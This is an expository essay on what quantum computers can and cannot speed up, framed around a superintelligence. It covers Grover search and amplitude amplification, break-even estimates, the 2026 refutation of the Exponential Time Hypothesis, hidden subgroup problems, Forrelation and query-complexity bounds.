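Blind search is rarely the best method available, because there is usually a way of guessing that does better than chance. *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation* (Brassard, Høyer and colleagues, 2000) showed how to speed up these methods too. If a method produces a correct solution with probability a, repeating it until it succeeds takes 1/a attempts on average. Amplitude amplification replaces Grover's uniform starting state with the superposition that the guessing method produces, and reflects about that state instead. It needs only about 1/√a rounds, even if a is not known in advance.

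The better a superintelligence is at guessing, the less a quantum computer adds. If a method succeeds once in a million attempts, amplitude amplification needs about 785 rounds, each of which runs the method once forwards and once backwards, so it cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 600. If a superintelligence improved the method until it succeeded once in a hundred attempts, amplitude amplification would cut the number of runs only about sixfold.

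The quantum computer also has to run the guessing method in superposition, without measuring anything along the way. This is reasonable for a short randomized procedure, but if a large neural network makes the guesses, every round would include running that network on quantum hardware, which would require enormous computing resources.

A related technique, amplitude estimation, estimates how often a method succeeds. After M rounds, its error is roughly proportional to 1/M, compared with 1/√M for ordinary random sampling. Proposals for pricing financial products on quantum computers often rely on this advantage.

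### Why extra machines help so little

Classical search divides perfectly among machines. A thousand computers can each search a thousandth of the list and finish in a thousandth of the time. If p quantum computers divide a list of N items, each needs about (π/4)√(N/p) rounds, so the time falls only by a factor of √p. A thousand quantum computers would therefore finish about 32 times as fast as one. The speedup is smaller because the probability of success grows with the square of the length of a run, and dividing one long run into many short ones loses much of that growth.

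Zalka proved that no other arrangement does substantially better, even if the machines share entangled states. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) describes a hybrid scheme that beats an established way of running Grover searches in parallel, but only in a lower-order term.

The effect is very large when the task is to find a secret 128-bit encryption key by trying keys. Grover's algorithm needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds, one after another, to search the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. At one microsecond a round, that takes about 460,000 years. To finish in one year, an attacker would need 460,000 squared, or about 2 × 10¹¹, quantum computers, which is about 25 for every person alive. A classical attack would still be far slower. A billion computers that each test a billion keys per second would need about five trillion years on average.

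One microsecond is also very optimistic, because each round has to run the whole cipher on quantum hardware. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) forecasts broad practical uses for machines that can perform between a billion and a trillion operations. The key search needs more than ten million times a trillion rounds, and each round contains many operations. Doubling the key length to 256 bits squares the number of keys, which cancels the quadratic speedup.

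### When a quadratic speedup pays off

Google's quantum team estimated how long a quantum computer would have to run before a quadratic speedup made up for its slower operations. In Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, the quantum computer checks M candidates and the classical one checks M². If one check takes time t_Q on the quantum machine and t_C on the classical one, they finish together when M = t_Q/t_C, after a running time of

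t_Q² / t_C

The number of candidates at which Grover's algorithm overtakes an ordinary search therefore grows with the square of how much slower each quantum check is. The team estimated that one error-corrected Toffoli gate takes about 170 microseconds on superconducting hardware. They compared this with one step of an ordinary processor, which takes a third of a nanosecond and can often do the work of thousands of Toffoli gates.

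Their most favourable example is a check with only 100 Toffoli gates, which is probably too simple to be useful. For this check, the quantum computer breaks even with one processor core after 2.4 hours. A more realistic example is simulated annealing, which looks for a good solution by making random changes, on a 512-variable problem. The table gives the break-even times against many classical processors working together. It includes hypothetical cubic and quartic speedups, which reduce M³ or M⁴ checks to M.

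| Speedup | Gain from classical parallel processing | Check with 100 Toffoli gates | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | None | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| Quadratic | 1,000-fold | 100 days | 880 years |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000-fold | 280 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 1,000,000-fold | 3.4 hours | 40 days |
| Quartic | 1,000,000-fold | 2.3 minutes | 4.9 hours |

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Hoefler, Häner and Troyer reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They compared a single modern chip with a hypothetical future quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits. For a quadratic speedup to pay off within about two weeks, each check could contain at most 68 elementary logical operations, which is too few for even one ordinary multiplication. Their quantum computer would also read data about 10,000 times more slowly than the chip, so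 searching a phone directory, Grover's example, is a poor use of his algorithm. The algorithm is better suited to searching items that the machine can compute from a short description.

Recent work has not overturned these estimates. *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026), which applies Grover search to a chemistry calculation, still cites them as evidence that modest error-corrected machines are unlikely to gain from quadratic speedups. *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle* (2026) converts a software condition for finding particular worlds in the video game Minecraft into quantum circuits. This adds operations that a count of queries leaves out. For example, the circuit has to undo its intermediate work after every check, because leftover information would prevent interference.

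### The dispute over opening the black box

In *Opening the Black Box Inside Grover's Algorithm*, Stoudenmire and Waintal (2023) raised a more basic objection: because a real quantum computer needs a circuit for the checking routine, a fair comparison should give the classical computer the same circuit.

They built a classical algorithm that takes advantage of having the circuit. After a single check, the state is the uniform superposition with a tiny part that identifies the marked item. A quantum computer needs many rounds to enlarge that part because it cannot read it out directly. A classical simulation stores the amplitudes in compressed form and can extract the part without enlarging it, so one simulated check can be enough if the simulation is feasible. Feasibility depends on how entangled the qubits become partway through the check, since the state between checks is always simple.

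In *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, Aaronson replied that complexity theorists had understood the difference between a black box and an explicit circuit for decades. He agreed that the speedup is no longer a theorem once the circuit is visible, but thought it very plausible for many problems. His main example was CircuitSAT, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. No one had found a classical method even slightly better than trying all the inputs. Waintal accepted CircuitSAT as a candidate for a real speedup. Ronald de Wolf asked the pair to change the preprint's original title, *Grover's Algorithm Offers No Quantum Advantage*, because they had no classical algorithm that solved satisfiability problems in general as fast as Grover's does. The later version has a milder title.

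Aaronson seems right about the theory, since an objection that works for some circuits doesn't remove the speedup for all of them. Stoudenmire and Waintal have a stronger case about practical use. They estimate that even on the hardest problems, a quantum computer would have to run for thousands of years before it overtook classical methods. They also show that the error allowed per round halves with every two bits added to the search, because the total error has to stay small. Error correction can keep errors that low, but it takes more resources as the search grows.

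If the checking routine is an external quantum device, the programmer may be unable to control its errors. Earlier theorems showed that a constant error rate per query eliminates Grover's advantage. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) shows an exception for errors that affect qubits locally. If the error rate is below about 5 in 10,000, a computer can combine noisy queries into less noisy ones and keep most of the speedup.

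### What could still change

Faster quantum hardware would help disproportionately, because the break-even time falls with the square of the gate speed. Babbush and colleagues calculate that gates 1,000 times faster would cut the break-even time in the annealing example from 880 years to under eight hours, even if parallel processing made the classical computer a thousand times faster. A superintelligence might find better error-correcting codes or hardware, and AI-designed circuits could reduce the computation needed for each check. But even with a perfect code, the computer would have to wait for measurements, which limit how fast error-corrected gates can run. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead* (2026) argues that the combined qubits and time needed with error correction cannot stay a fixed multiple of what an ideal computer would need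 as computations grow.

A quadratic speedup would also help more on a problem that classical computers cannot work on in parallel. Such problems are uncommon in search, because testing one candidate seldom depends on the result of testing another.

The theorem does not rule out faster search with a different kind of query. Grover showed in *Quantum computers can search arbitrarily large databases by a single query* that one query is enough if each query can be a yes-or-no question about many items together. But a classical computer could use such queries to halve the list repeatedly and would need only about 20 for a million items, so the quantum computer would save little. The proof also relies on quantum mechanics being exactly linear, and no experiment has found that it isn't.

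The most promising way around the limit is to use information about the problem. *On Multi-Constrained Path Finding utilizing Grover Search and Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) notes that quantum algorithms can find two inputs with the same output in about N^(1/3) queries, fewer than Grover's √N. But the classical method for a typical version of that problem takes only about √N, so the speedup is smaller than quadratic. Another quantum method searches a tree of partial solutions and abandons branches that cannot work. Its speedup is quadratic, like Grover's, but the tree may be far smaller than the full list of candidates. Classical computers benefit from the smaller tree too, so much of the improvement would come from understanding the problem, which a superintelligence could do without a quantum computer.

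## Whether quantum computers could solve NP-complete problems

An efficient quantum algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would let quantum computers efficiently solve every problem in NP, including scheduling and finding short mathematical proofs. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

The usual test case is 3-SAT. An instance has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in (a or b or not c). The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

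If P equals NP, then BQP contains NP, since BQP contains P. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, points out that we don't know whether an efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems would imply that P equals NP, or have any other consequence that classical theorists find implausible. A proof that BQP does not contain NP would also prove that P and NP differ, so it is at least as hard to find, but a proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether BQP contains NP.

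### A formula reveals more than a black box

The best-known evidence against a fast quantum algorithm is the limit on blind search, which can only test assignments and needs about √N tests to search N of them. For n variables that is about 2^(n/2) tests, or 10¹⁵ for 100 variables. But the limit does not apply to an algorithm that reads the formula. A failed test rules out only one assignment, while reading the clause (a or b or not c) rules out every assignment in which a and b are false and c is true. With 100 variables, that is 2⁹⁷ assignments, an eighth of the total.

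2-SAT, in which each clause has two variables, shows how much an algorithm can gain by using the formula itself. A black box that tests assignments for a 2-SAT formula is just as hard to search as one for a 3-SAT formula. But a clause (a or b) means that if a is false, b must be true, and an ordinary computer can follow chains of these forced choices to solve 2-SAT in linear time. The √N theorem applies to both problems, so it isn't a reason to think 3-SAT is hard. The better reason is that people have tried for decades to exploit the structure of 3-SAT formulas as effectively and have failed.

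A slightly more informative box removes the limit. Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Umesh Vazirani considered one that reports how many clauses an assignment satisfies. This number is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the variables, so its values on assignments with at most three true variables determine its values on all the others. For 100 variables, 166,751 queries are enough to work out everything the box could report. The problem may still be hard, but the remaining difficulty lies in computation that the query model doesn't count.

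### Oracle results in both directions

Theorists often compare two complexity classes by giving both kinds of machine the same black box, or oracle. Bennett and colleagues' proof of the √N limit gives an oracle relative to which NP is not contained in BQP. One query to this oracle is enough to check a solution, but a quantum computer needs exponentially many to find one.

Aaronson showed that, relative to a suitable oracle, quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently even if they receive a helpful quantum state in advance. The state may take any amount of time to prepare, but it must have polynomial size and depend only on the length of the input. Relative to such an oracle, a superintelligence that spent years preparing the state still could not use it to solve every formula of a given size efficiently, because a measurement extracts only a tiny part of what the state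 encodes.

In 2018, Ran Raz and Avishay Tal found an oracle that separates the classes in the other direction. Relative to it, BQP contains a problem outside the whole polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with P and NP. An NP problem asks whether there is an x with some easily checked property. The next level includes questions such as whether there is an x that works for every y, and each higher level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every".

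Raz and Tal's oracle holds two long lists of plus and minus signs. Either both lists are random, or the second is slightly correlated with a kind of Fourier transform of the first. A quantum computer puts the first list into its amplitudes, applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit and compares the result with the second list. One query gives only a small hint, but a modest number of repetitions makes the answer reliable. Raz and Tal proved that machines in the polynomial hierarchy can barely distinguish the two cases. The correlation is spread so thinly over the lists that any small group of entries looks almost random.

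These results are the main formal reason for thinking that neither NP nor BQP contains the other. Outside the black-box setting, 3-SAT is the natural candidate for a problem in NP but not in BQP. A candidate for a problem in BQP but not in NP is deciding whether a given quantum program will probably answer "yes", given a promise that the probability is not close to one half. A quantum computer can run the program, but nobody knows of a short proof of the answer that a classical computer could always check. Factoring is not an example, because the factors are such a proof.

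Aaronson, DeVon Ingram and William Kretschmer later found an oracle relative to which P equals NP but BQP is still larger than P. So even if a superintelligence found a fast classical method for every NP problem, quantum hardware might still be useful to it.

But oracle results can mislead. IP is the class of problems for which a powerful but untrusted prover can convince an ordinary computer of a "yes" answer through a conversation. IP equals PSPACE, which contains BQP. Yet, as the title of *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) indicates, IP does not contain BQP relative to some oracle. The proof that IP equals PSPACE avoids the oracle obstacle by working with the formula itself. An efficient quantum algorithm for 3-SAT would have to do something similar.

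### Schöning's random walk

In 1999, Uwe Schöning published a simple algorithm for 3-SAT that uses the clauses to guide its search. It starts from a random assignment of the variables. While any clause is unsatisfied, it picks one of those clauses and flips one of its three variables at random. If it hasn't succeeded after 3n flips, where n is the number of variables, it starts again from a new random assignment.

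This works because every unsatisfied clause has at least one variable whose value differs from its value in any given satisfying assignment, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of moving closer to that assignment. From a start with d wrong variables, the chance of reaching a solution is roughly 1 in 2ᵈ. Each variable in a random start is equally likely to be right or wrong, so on average it contributes a factor of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. One run therefore succeeds with probability about (3/4)ⁿ, and the algorithm needs about (4/3)ⁿ runs.

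Each run is a short randomized procedure, so a quantum computer can use amplitude amplification to reduce the number of runs to about the square root of the classical number. The table ignores polynomial factors.

| Method for 3-SAT | Machine | Growth | Repetitions for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every assignment | Classical | 2ⁿ | 10³⁰ |
| Grover's algorithm | Quantum | 1.414ⁿ | 10¹⁵ |
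| Schöning's algorithm | Classical | 1.334ⁿ | 3 × 10¹² |
| Schöning's algorithm with amplitude amplification | Quantum | 1.155ⁿ | 2 × 10⁶ |

Three years after Grover's paper, a classical algorithm that reads the clauses already needed fewer steps than a quantum algorithm that doesn't. Combining the two ideas would, in theory, take even fewer steps. Later classical algorithms reduced the base of the exponential running time only from 1.334 to about 1.307, and many theorists came to believe that it could never get arbitrarily close to 1.

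### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had turned a version of this belief into the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the algorithm's running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

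2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

where the O hides a constant. The algorithm is classical and deterministic. It counts the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any, and it works for clauses of any fixed length.

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed almost immediately. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof a month later, and that they used ChatGPT extensively for it.

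Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that Anthropic's method turns a 3-SAT formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits and every node has a table of numbers. The number of satisfying assignments is a sum of products of table entries over all possible strings. Computing this sum directly would take exponential time.

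The algorithm replaces the condition that two nodes agree on their shared string with a combination of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted, which cancel where the nodes disagree. Each term takes less computation to evaluate. The algorithm then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each further level of recursion squares the size of network that the algorithm can handle, which doubles the logarithm of that size, and reduces the exponent in the running time by a factor of about √2. This produces the √(log n) in the running time. The cancellation resembles interference but uses ordinary arithmetic.

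The improvement grows extremely slowly with n. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the hidden constant, the fraction log log n / √(log n) falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, which is not far below the number of atoms in the observable universe. The real constants are much worse. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, even after his improvements, would need about 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables to beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion could beat them below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

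For very large n, though, the new algorithms are faster than every quantum algorithm in the table, because their exponents grow more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states the "quantum strong" form of the hypothesis, that for long enough clauses no quantum algorithm takes substantially fewer than 2^(n/2) steps. A quantum computer can run the new classical algorithms, so they refute this form as well as the original.

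Nobody appears to have published a quantum speedup of the new algorithms. Amplitude amplification has no obvious use here, since a deterministic calculation has no small probability of success to amplify. A researcher who predicted in 1999 that quantum computers would have a square-root advantage on 3-SAT would have been wrong about large inputs, and could not have foreseen this from the theory of quantum search. The prediction could still hold for inputs of practical size, where the new algorithms are useless.

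### What the refutation leaves standing

The new algorithms don't speed up all NP-complete problems equally. Fortnow notes that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best classical algorithms take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. The usual translation of the problem into 3-SAT uses about n² variables, and even a slightly subexponential algorithm on that many variables would take far more than 2ⁿ steps. In 2018, Ambainis and colleagues found a quantum algorithm for the problem that takes about 1.73ⁿ steps. It combines Grover search with a classical method that stores and reuses partial results, and its speedup is less than quadratic.

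The Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, has also not been refuted. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The paper also shows that many lower bounds derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under this assumption, with slightly smaller exponents. For formulas with clauses of unlimited length, it is still open whether any classical algorithm does substantially better than 2ⁿ steps, so Grover's algorithm may keep its advantage there.

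### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December, but a related question had just been settled. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s. It concerns circuits that only add and multiply. Small circuits of this kind can compute a matrix's determinant, but the new proofs show that they can't compute its permanent, which is the same sum of products of entries without the minus signs. Ordinary computers can do more with bits than add and multiply, so the result doesn't settle P versus NP.

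Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96. He wrote the next day that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". Fortnow also believes that P and NP differ, but he sees no good approach and does not expect a proof in his lifetime. Even if Aaronson is right, the proof would settle the question for quantum computers only if it covered quantum circuits as well as classical ones.

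### Physics that would make NP-complete problems easy

Quantum mechanics could turn out to be incomplete, and several hypothetical changes to it would bring NP-complete problems within reach.

The proof of the √N limit depends on the fact that ordinary quantum gates, which are linear, cannot enlarge the tiny difference that one solution makes to the state. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed in 1998 that certain nonlinear gates could double this difference repeatedly, which would make it detectable after a number of steps proportional to n.

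Postselection, the power to choose a measurement's result as long as its probability is not zero, would also let a quantum computer solve NP-complete problems. The computer could mark the satisfying assignments of a formula in a superposition, choose the result "marked" and read out a solution. In a real laboratory, the only way to get that result is to repeat the experiment until it turns up, which could take about 2ⁿ attempts for a formula with n variables. Aaronson proved that quantum computers with postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PP, a class that contains all of NP.

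Closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that return to their own past, would be more powerful still. Suppose a computer receives an assignment from its own future. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the computer sends it back unchanged. Otherwise, it sends back the next one on the list. David Deutsch's consistency rule requires what enters the past to match what leaves the future. If the formula has a solution, only solutions meet this condition, so the computer receives one without searching for it. Aaronson and John Watrous proved that with such curves, classical and quantum computers would be equally powerful and could both solve every problem in PSPACE.

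Aaronson regards these consequences as evidence against the physics. He suggests that the hardness of NP-complete problems might one day be treated like the second law of thermodynamics, so that a proposed theory would be suspect simply because it made them easy. He also observes that most physical proposals for solving these problems would work just as well on a black box, because they would make blind search fast without using anything about the formula. He challenges physicists to find a proposal that works only by exploiting the formula's structure.

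Finding the shortest network that connects a set of pegs is an NP-hard problem, and according to folklore, soap films between glass plates solve it quickly. Scott Aaronson bought the plates and tested this. With three or four pegs, the films usually formed the shortest network, but with more they often settled into a longer one, and sometimes they didn't connect all the pegs.

Comparing Aaronson's principle to the second law of thermodynamics overstates the support for it, since a huge body of experiment supports the second law and nobody has even proved that P and NP differ. A stronger, independent objection to nonlinear quantum mechanics is that many versions would allow signals to travel faster than light. A superintelligence that discovered new physics would have reason to check what that physics implied about computation, but it could not use Aaronson's principle to show that the physics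 was wrong.

### What would settle the question

A single polynomial-time quantum algorithm for 3-SAT would show that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. If a superintelligence found one and proved that it worked, a proof checker could verify the proof before anyone built a machine large enough to run the algorithm. Good results on test formulas would not be enough. Supporters of adiabatic algorithms, which slowly steer a quantum system towards a solution, first relied on simulations with at most about 20 variables, and other researchers then constructed formulas on which the basic version takes exponential time.

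Showing that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently requires a proof that every fast quantum algorithm fails on some formulas, including algorithms that read the clauses. If someone proved that an efficient quantum algorithm for 3-SAT would make P equal NP, then a proof that P and NP differ would rule out the quantum algorithm as well. Proving that implication would require using the structure of the formula, because Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer also found an oracle relative to which quantum computers solve every NP problem efficiently while P and NP remain different.

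## What kind of structure a superpolynomial speedup needs

A 3-SAT formula has plenty of structure, but nobody has found a way to exploit it with interference. Quantum computers can exploit the structure of some other problems. The easiest of these to follow step by step is the one Daniel Simon used to prove an exponential gap between quantum and classical query counts.

### Simon's problem with three bits

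Simon's box labels every string of n bits, and two strings share a label exactly when flipping a hidden pattern of bits turns one into the other. If n is 3 and the hidden pattern is 110, flipping the first two bits leaves the label unchanged. The box might give label A to 000 and 110, B to 001 and 111, C to 010 and 100, and D to 011 and 101.

The quantum algorithm puts all eight strings in superposition and queries the box once, which attaches to each string its label. Measuring the label gives one of the four at random, say C, and leaves only the strings that carry it:

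(|010⟩ + |100⟩)/√2

These strings differ by the hidden pattern, so seeing both would reveal it. But a measurement shows only one, and the next run will probably produce a different label. The algorithm instead applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit. Each string then contributes 1/4 or −1/4 to the amplitude of every possible outcome. The contribution is negative if the number of positions where the string and the outcome both have a 1 is odd.

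| Outcome | From 010 | From 100 | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1/2 |
| 001 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1/2 |
| 010 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| 011 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| 100 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 101 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 110 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| 111 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

The surviving outcomes all have an even number of 1s in the places where the hidden pattern has a 1. A different label would change some signs but leave the same four outcomes. Each run therefore gives a random clue about the pattern. The outcome 001 means that the pattern's third bit is 0, and 110 means that its first two bits are equal. The pattern can't be 000, so these two clues show that it is 110. For n bits, n − 1 independent clues are enough, and an ordinary computer can solve them as linear equations.

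A classical computer learns almost nothing until it happens on two strings with the same label, which is why it needs about √(2ⁿ) queries.

Very few boxes satisfy Simon's promise. If someone chose each label at random from 2ⁿ possibilities, the box would satisfy it 14 percent of the time for n = 2, about once in 1,400 times for n = 3, and about four times in ten billion for n = 4.

### Hidden subgroups

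Simon's problem belongs to a family called the hidden subgroup problem. A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a square, in which doing one operation after another always gives an operation in the collection. A subgroup is a smaller group within it. The box labels the operations so that two share a label exactly when they differ by a member of a hidden subgroup, and the task is to find that subgroup. In Simon's problem, the operations are the 2ⁿ ways of flipping n bits, and the hidden subgroup consists of flipping the bits in the hidden pattern and flipping nothing. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) describes the period finding in Shor's algorithm as the same mechanism in a different group.

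Bit flips commute, meaning their order makes no difference. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) explains that a quantum computer can solve the problem efficiently for every finite group with this property, and that most exponential separations between quantum and classical computing come from such groups. The algorithm follows the same steps as Simon's but replaces the Hadamard gates with a Fourier transform suited to the group.

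The order in which elements are combined does matter in the dihedral group, which consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with N sides. Mark Ettinger, Peter Høyer and Emanuel Knill proved that a quantum computer can solve the hidden subgroup problem for any finite group with a number of queries polynomial in the number of digits of the group's size. But *Beyond LWE* (2026) points out that extracting the answer from the resulting quantum states may still take exponential time. Nobody knows how to turn the exponential speedup in the query model into one on an actual quantum computer for the dihedral group.

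The difficulty lies in the form the clues take. Each query yields a random number y below N, called a label, and one qubit in the state

(|0⟩ + ω^(dy)|1⟩)/√2

where ω = e^(2πi/N) and d identifies the hidden reflection. If the algorithm could choose the labels, powers of two would reveal d one binary digit at a time. With random labels it has to manufacture useful ones. Greg Kuperberg's algorithm does this by pairing qubits whose labels end in the same digits, so that those digits cancel. Each pairing uses up qubits, and the whole process takes about 2 to the power √(log N) steps, with a constant in the exponent. That is far fewer than N but still more than any polynomial in log N.

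A claimed polynomial-time algorithm for the dihedral problem appeared in August 2026 but turned out not to work. In *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms*, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved that an algorithm of this type fails if, after an early measurement, it discards substantially more than log n of each label's n bits. The August algorithm used only about the top third of the bits. *Beyond LWE*, from October, treats an efficient solution as hypothetical. Much of the interest in such a solution comes from its consequences for lattice cryptography. In November, *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) addressed a variant whose secret is a list of numbers and whose modulus has only small prime factors.

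There is also no known polynomial-time algorithm for the symmetric group, which contains every way of rearranging n objects. A solution would decide graph isomorphism, though Babai's classical algorithm has made that less valuable. For both groups, the promise provides enough structure and the queries collect enough information, but no one has found an efficient measurement. No theorem rules one out, so a superintelligence could plausibly find a new speedup here.

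### Forrelation: structure without a hidden symmetry

Some exponential gaps do not involve hidden subgroups. Forrelation is one example. Its input is two lists of N plus and minus signs, and the task is to decide whether the second list resembles the Fourier transform of the first or is nearly unrelated to that transform. Raz and Tal used a version of this problem for their oracle.

Lists of four signs are enough to show the method. Suppose the first list is +, +, +, −. Looking it up in superposition gives

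½ (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ − |11⟩)

Applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit computes the Fourier transform. This list is its own Fourier transform, so the state stays the same. The computer then multiplies the amplitudes by the signs in the second list. If that list is also +, +, +, −, every amplitude becomes +½, and a last round of Hadamard gates gives 00 with certainty. If it is +, +, −, +, two amplitudes are positive and two negative, so the outcome is never 00. A refined version uses one more qubit to look up both lists in a single query.

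A classical computer has trouble because every entry of the transform depends equally on all the entries of the first list, so reading a few entries of that list gives almost no information about any entry of the second. Aaronson and Ambainis (2014), in *Forrelation*, proved that one quantum query can replace about √N/log N queries by a randomized classical algorithm, and that no one-query quantum algorithm can achieve a much larger gap. Sherstov, Storozhenko and Wu (2020) and, independently, Nikhil Bansal and Makrand Sinha widened the gap by using longer chains of transforms. For any small fixed ε, a constant number of quantum queries replaces about N^(1−ε) classical ones, nearly the whole input. Ye (2026), in *Separations Between Randomized and Exact Quantum Query Complexity for Boolean Functions*, obtained the same gap for quantum algorithms that never make a mistake.

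Each Forrelation list can look entirely random by itself. The structure is a relation between the lists that becomes visible only after a Fourier transform, which a quantum computer can perform in very few steps.

### Why yes-or-no questions need a promise

When a problem has no promise, so every possible input is allowed, quantum computers give at most a polynomial speedup in queries on yes-or-no questions. Beals and his colleagues proved this in *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* (1998), showing that if a quantum algorithm needs Q queries, a classical algorithm that uses no randomness needs at most 4096Q⁶.

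The argument counts separate blocks of bits in an input such that flipping any one block changes the answer. Let b be the largest such count over all inputs. For "is there a 1 among these N bits?", b is N, because flipping any bit of the all-zero input changes the answer.

1. A quantum algorithm has to notice a change in any of the b blocks, which is like a blind search among b places. It therefore needs at least about √b queries. In exact form, b is at most 16Q².
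2. A classical algorithm can pick a set of at most b² bits that might prove the answer is "yes", and read them. If they don't, it picks another set consistent with everything it has read. After at most b rounds the answer is certain, so b³ queries are enough.
3. Replacing b by 16Q² gives 4096Q⁶.

The first step fails when there is a promise, because flipping a block may produce an input that the promise excludes, and the algorithm doesn't have to answer correctly on such an input. In Simon's problem, changing a single label breaks the pairing, so hardly any small change produces another allowed box.

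The exponent has since come down to four. *Open Problems Related to Quantum Query Complexity* (2021) recounts that until 2015 most researchers expected Grover's quadratic speedup to be the largest possible without a promise. That year, *Separations in Query Complexity Based on Pointer Functions* presented a question with a gap of about Q to Q⁴. Its input contains pointers between entries, which help a quantum algorithm check a candidate answer quickly. Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems* describes how Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which concerns how Boolean functions respond to flipped bits, led to a matching upper limit of Q⁴.

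Randomized classical algorithms might have done better than deterministic ones, and for them the largest gap lay between the third and fourth power. OpenAI published a nearly quartic separation in October 2026, and Ye adapted its construction. Ignoring constants, the fourth-power limit would allow a hundred quantum queries to replace a hundred million classical ones, although the problems that achieve this are artificial.

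### What the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture adds

Beals's theorem assumes that the quantum algorithm gives a reliable answer on every input. An algorithm might instead be reliable on most inputs and give an almost random answer on the others. Aaronson and Ambainis asked whether such an algorithm could use exponentially fewer queries than a classical one on random inputs. After T queries, the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits, which let them reduce the question to one about polynomials.

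They defined the influence of a bit as the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by Physical Superintelligence, gives this example with four bits:

p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes p by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes p by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so x₁ has an influence of 0.02, as does x₂.

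The conjecture was that any low-degree polynomial with values between 0 and 1 has an influential bit, unless it is nearly constant. A majority vote among a million people shows why the degree must be low. The result can be yes or no and a single vote almost never decides it, but expressing it takes a polynomial of very high degree. The average of a million bits has degree 1 and no influential bit, but it is nearly always close to one half, so there is little to predict.

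Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, proved that if the degree is at most d and the variance at least ε, some bit has influence at least

(ε/d)⁷

For the four-bit example, the variance is 0.0725 and the degree is 2, so the theorem guarantees an influence of only about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, while the true influence is 0.25. But the guaranteed value does not shrink as the number of bits grows. Earlier bounds did not shrink with the number of bits either, but they fell exponentially with the degree, and therefore with the number of quantum queries.

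### Imitating a quantum algorithm by reading influential bits

A classical computer can use the theorem to predict a quantum algorithm's answer. It works out the polynomial p, reads the most influential bit, substitutes that bit's value into p, and repeats. It stops when the remaining polynomial's variance is small enough, then outputs that polynomial's average.

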